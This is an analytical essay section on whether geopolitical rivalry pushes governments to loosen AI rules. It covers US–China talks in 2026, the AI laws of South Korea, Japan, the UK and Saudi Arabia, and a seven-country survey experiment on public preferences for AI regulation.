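The claim about rivalry allows for restraint by agreement, which the two most exposed states, the United States and China, have begun to discuss. Their trade negotiators talked about AI in September 2026, in meetings that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described as candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Washington days later and announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

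Bessent set out the plans in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Sharing test methods is easier to agree on than a limit because it would help both sides without slowing either.

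The main result of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November was a spoken commitment about military AI, and accounts of it differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, since it would let a drone choose a target during an operation a human had started. The Chinese state news agency's more general summary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

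The promise has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both versions of the new promise cover more kinds of force, but inspectors could not easily check either, because a government can put a person in front of a screen and give them three seconds to approve whatever the machine suggests.

Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said farm trade was much easier to settle than AI or chips. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

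Neither government has shown much interest in slowing its companies. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed his warnings about AI as a hoax and Beijing called them "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation at Shenzhen, where he said that AI was "almost completely good" but that its bad elements needed careful management. So far the dialogue has produced a warning channel, a plan to share testing methods and a promise about military decisions, none of which limits how fast a company develops its models.

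### Four smaller players

South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and provide human oversight of "high-impact" uses, such as in health care and lending. The government presented the law as a way to build trust and help industry. The largest fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even so, South Korea added these duties while it was trying to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

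**Japan** passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it relies on their cooperation. A year earlier, a group in the governing party had proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models. The government justified the lighter law on the grounds that Japan invested in AI and used it less than other countries did. This worry about falling behind was mainly economic.

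**The United Kingdom** hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. It has not introduced a bill, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 did not list one. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If so, an ally's preferences weakened British restraint more than a rival's progress did.

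**Saudi Arabia**'s technology regulator published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres on Saudi territory under another country's law. A data centre in Riyadh serving a European government could then follow European rules. The draft fits the theory of regulatory competition, since its purpose is to attract investment. But it fits neither a race to the bottom nor a general tightening, because the strictness of the rules would depend on the customer.

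### An experiment in seven countries

Voters might push governments to loosen rules if they felt their country was losing a race. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which kinds of regulation people prefer when they have to choose. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

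Each participant read pairs of invented proposals, chose the one they preferred in each pair, and rated every proposal from 1 to 7. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and set either national or international rules, giving eight possible combinations. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed people's choices. Participants judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading about the benefits and risks of each.

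Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent against 44). The preferences for government control and international rules were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas, including war, where rivalry should matter most.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
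|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, among the strongest preferences | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | Safety, among the strongest preferences | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, among the strongest preferences | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety, somewhat weaker | Companies, slightly | International |
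| South Africa | Safety, somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modest | No clear preference | International |

The results for the United States and China are the most useful for testing the claim about rivalry. Only people in these two countries, the leading AI powers, did not prefer international rules, which may reflect their positions in the AI race. But Americans strongly preferred safety, while the Chinese result could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth because their countries are at an earlier stage of economic development. If so, exposure to rivalry does not explain attitudes to safety very well.

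People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no clear difference. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than others did. Since governments recruit heavily from this group, officials may underestimate how much the public wants safety.

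The experiment did not tell people that a safer rule would help a foreign rival, so it cannot show what they would accept in a race. The word "safety" also appeals to people when no drawback is attached. The American polls by Change Research did name a drawback, so they are better evidence on that point.

### Did the more exposed states loosen more?

| State | Frontier exposure | Military exposure | Direction since 2023 | Main stated reason |
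|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | Federal rules looser, several state laws tighter | Lead over China, growth |
| China | High | High | Rules on public services tighter, general law postponed | Social stability, development |
| South Korea | Medium | High | Tighter, with fines postponed | Trust in AI, industrial growth |
| Japan | Medium | High | New law without fines | Low investment in AI and low use of it |
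| United Kingdom | Medium | Medium | Promised bill not introduced | Growth |
| European Union | Low to medium | Medium | High-risk duties later, frontier duties in force | Late standards, cost to businesses |
| Saudi Arabia | Low | High | Draft law to host data centres under foreign law | Investment |

The more exposed states did not consistently loosen their rules more. The United States fits the prediction at the federal level, but China, which is equally exposed, added binding rules. The European Union, which has much less at stake at the frontier, delayed more existing duties than either. Seven cases are too few for a statistical test, and a different judgement about what counts as loosening could change how some of them are classified. For example, giving most weight to the missing Chinese law would lend the claim more support.

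Military exposure is particularly hard to judge from these laws because the European and South Korean ones exempt military AI. A government that fears attack can buy AI for its army without changing the rules for hospitals or banks. A hostile neighbour is therefore a weak reason to loosen civilian rules, and few of the stated reasons for loosening them mention one.

South Korea and Japan come closest to a controlled comparison. Both are rich democracies and American allies that face North Korea and China, and they passed their first general AI laws within six months of each other. South Korea's law imposes duties backed by small fines, while Japan's relies on cooperation and has no fines. Rivalry may have contributed to both laws, but it left each government free to decide how strict to be.
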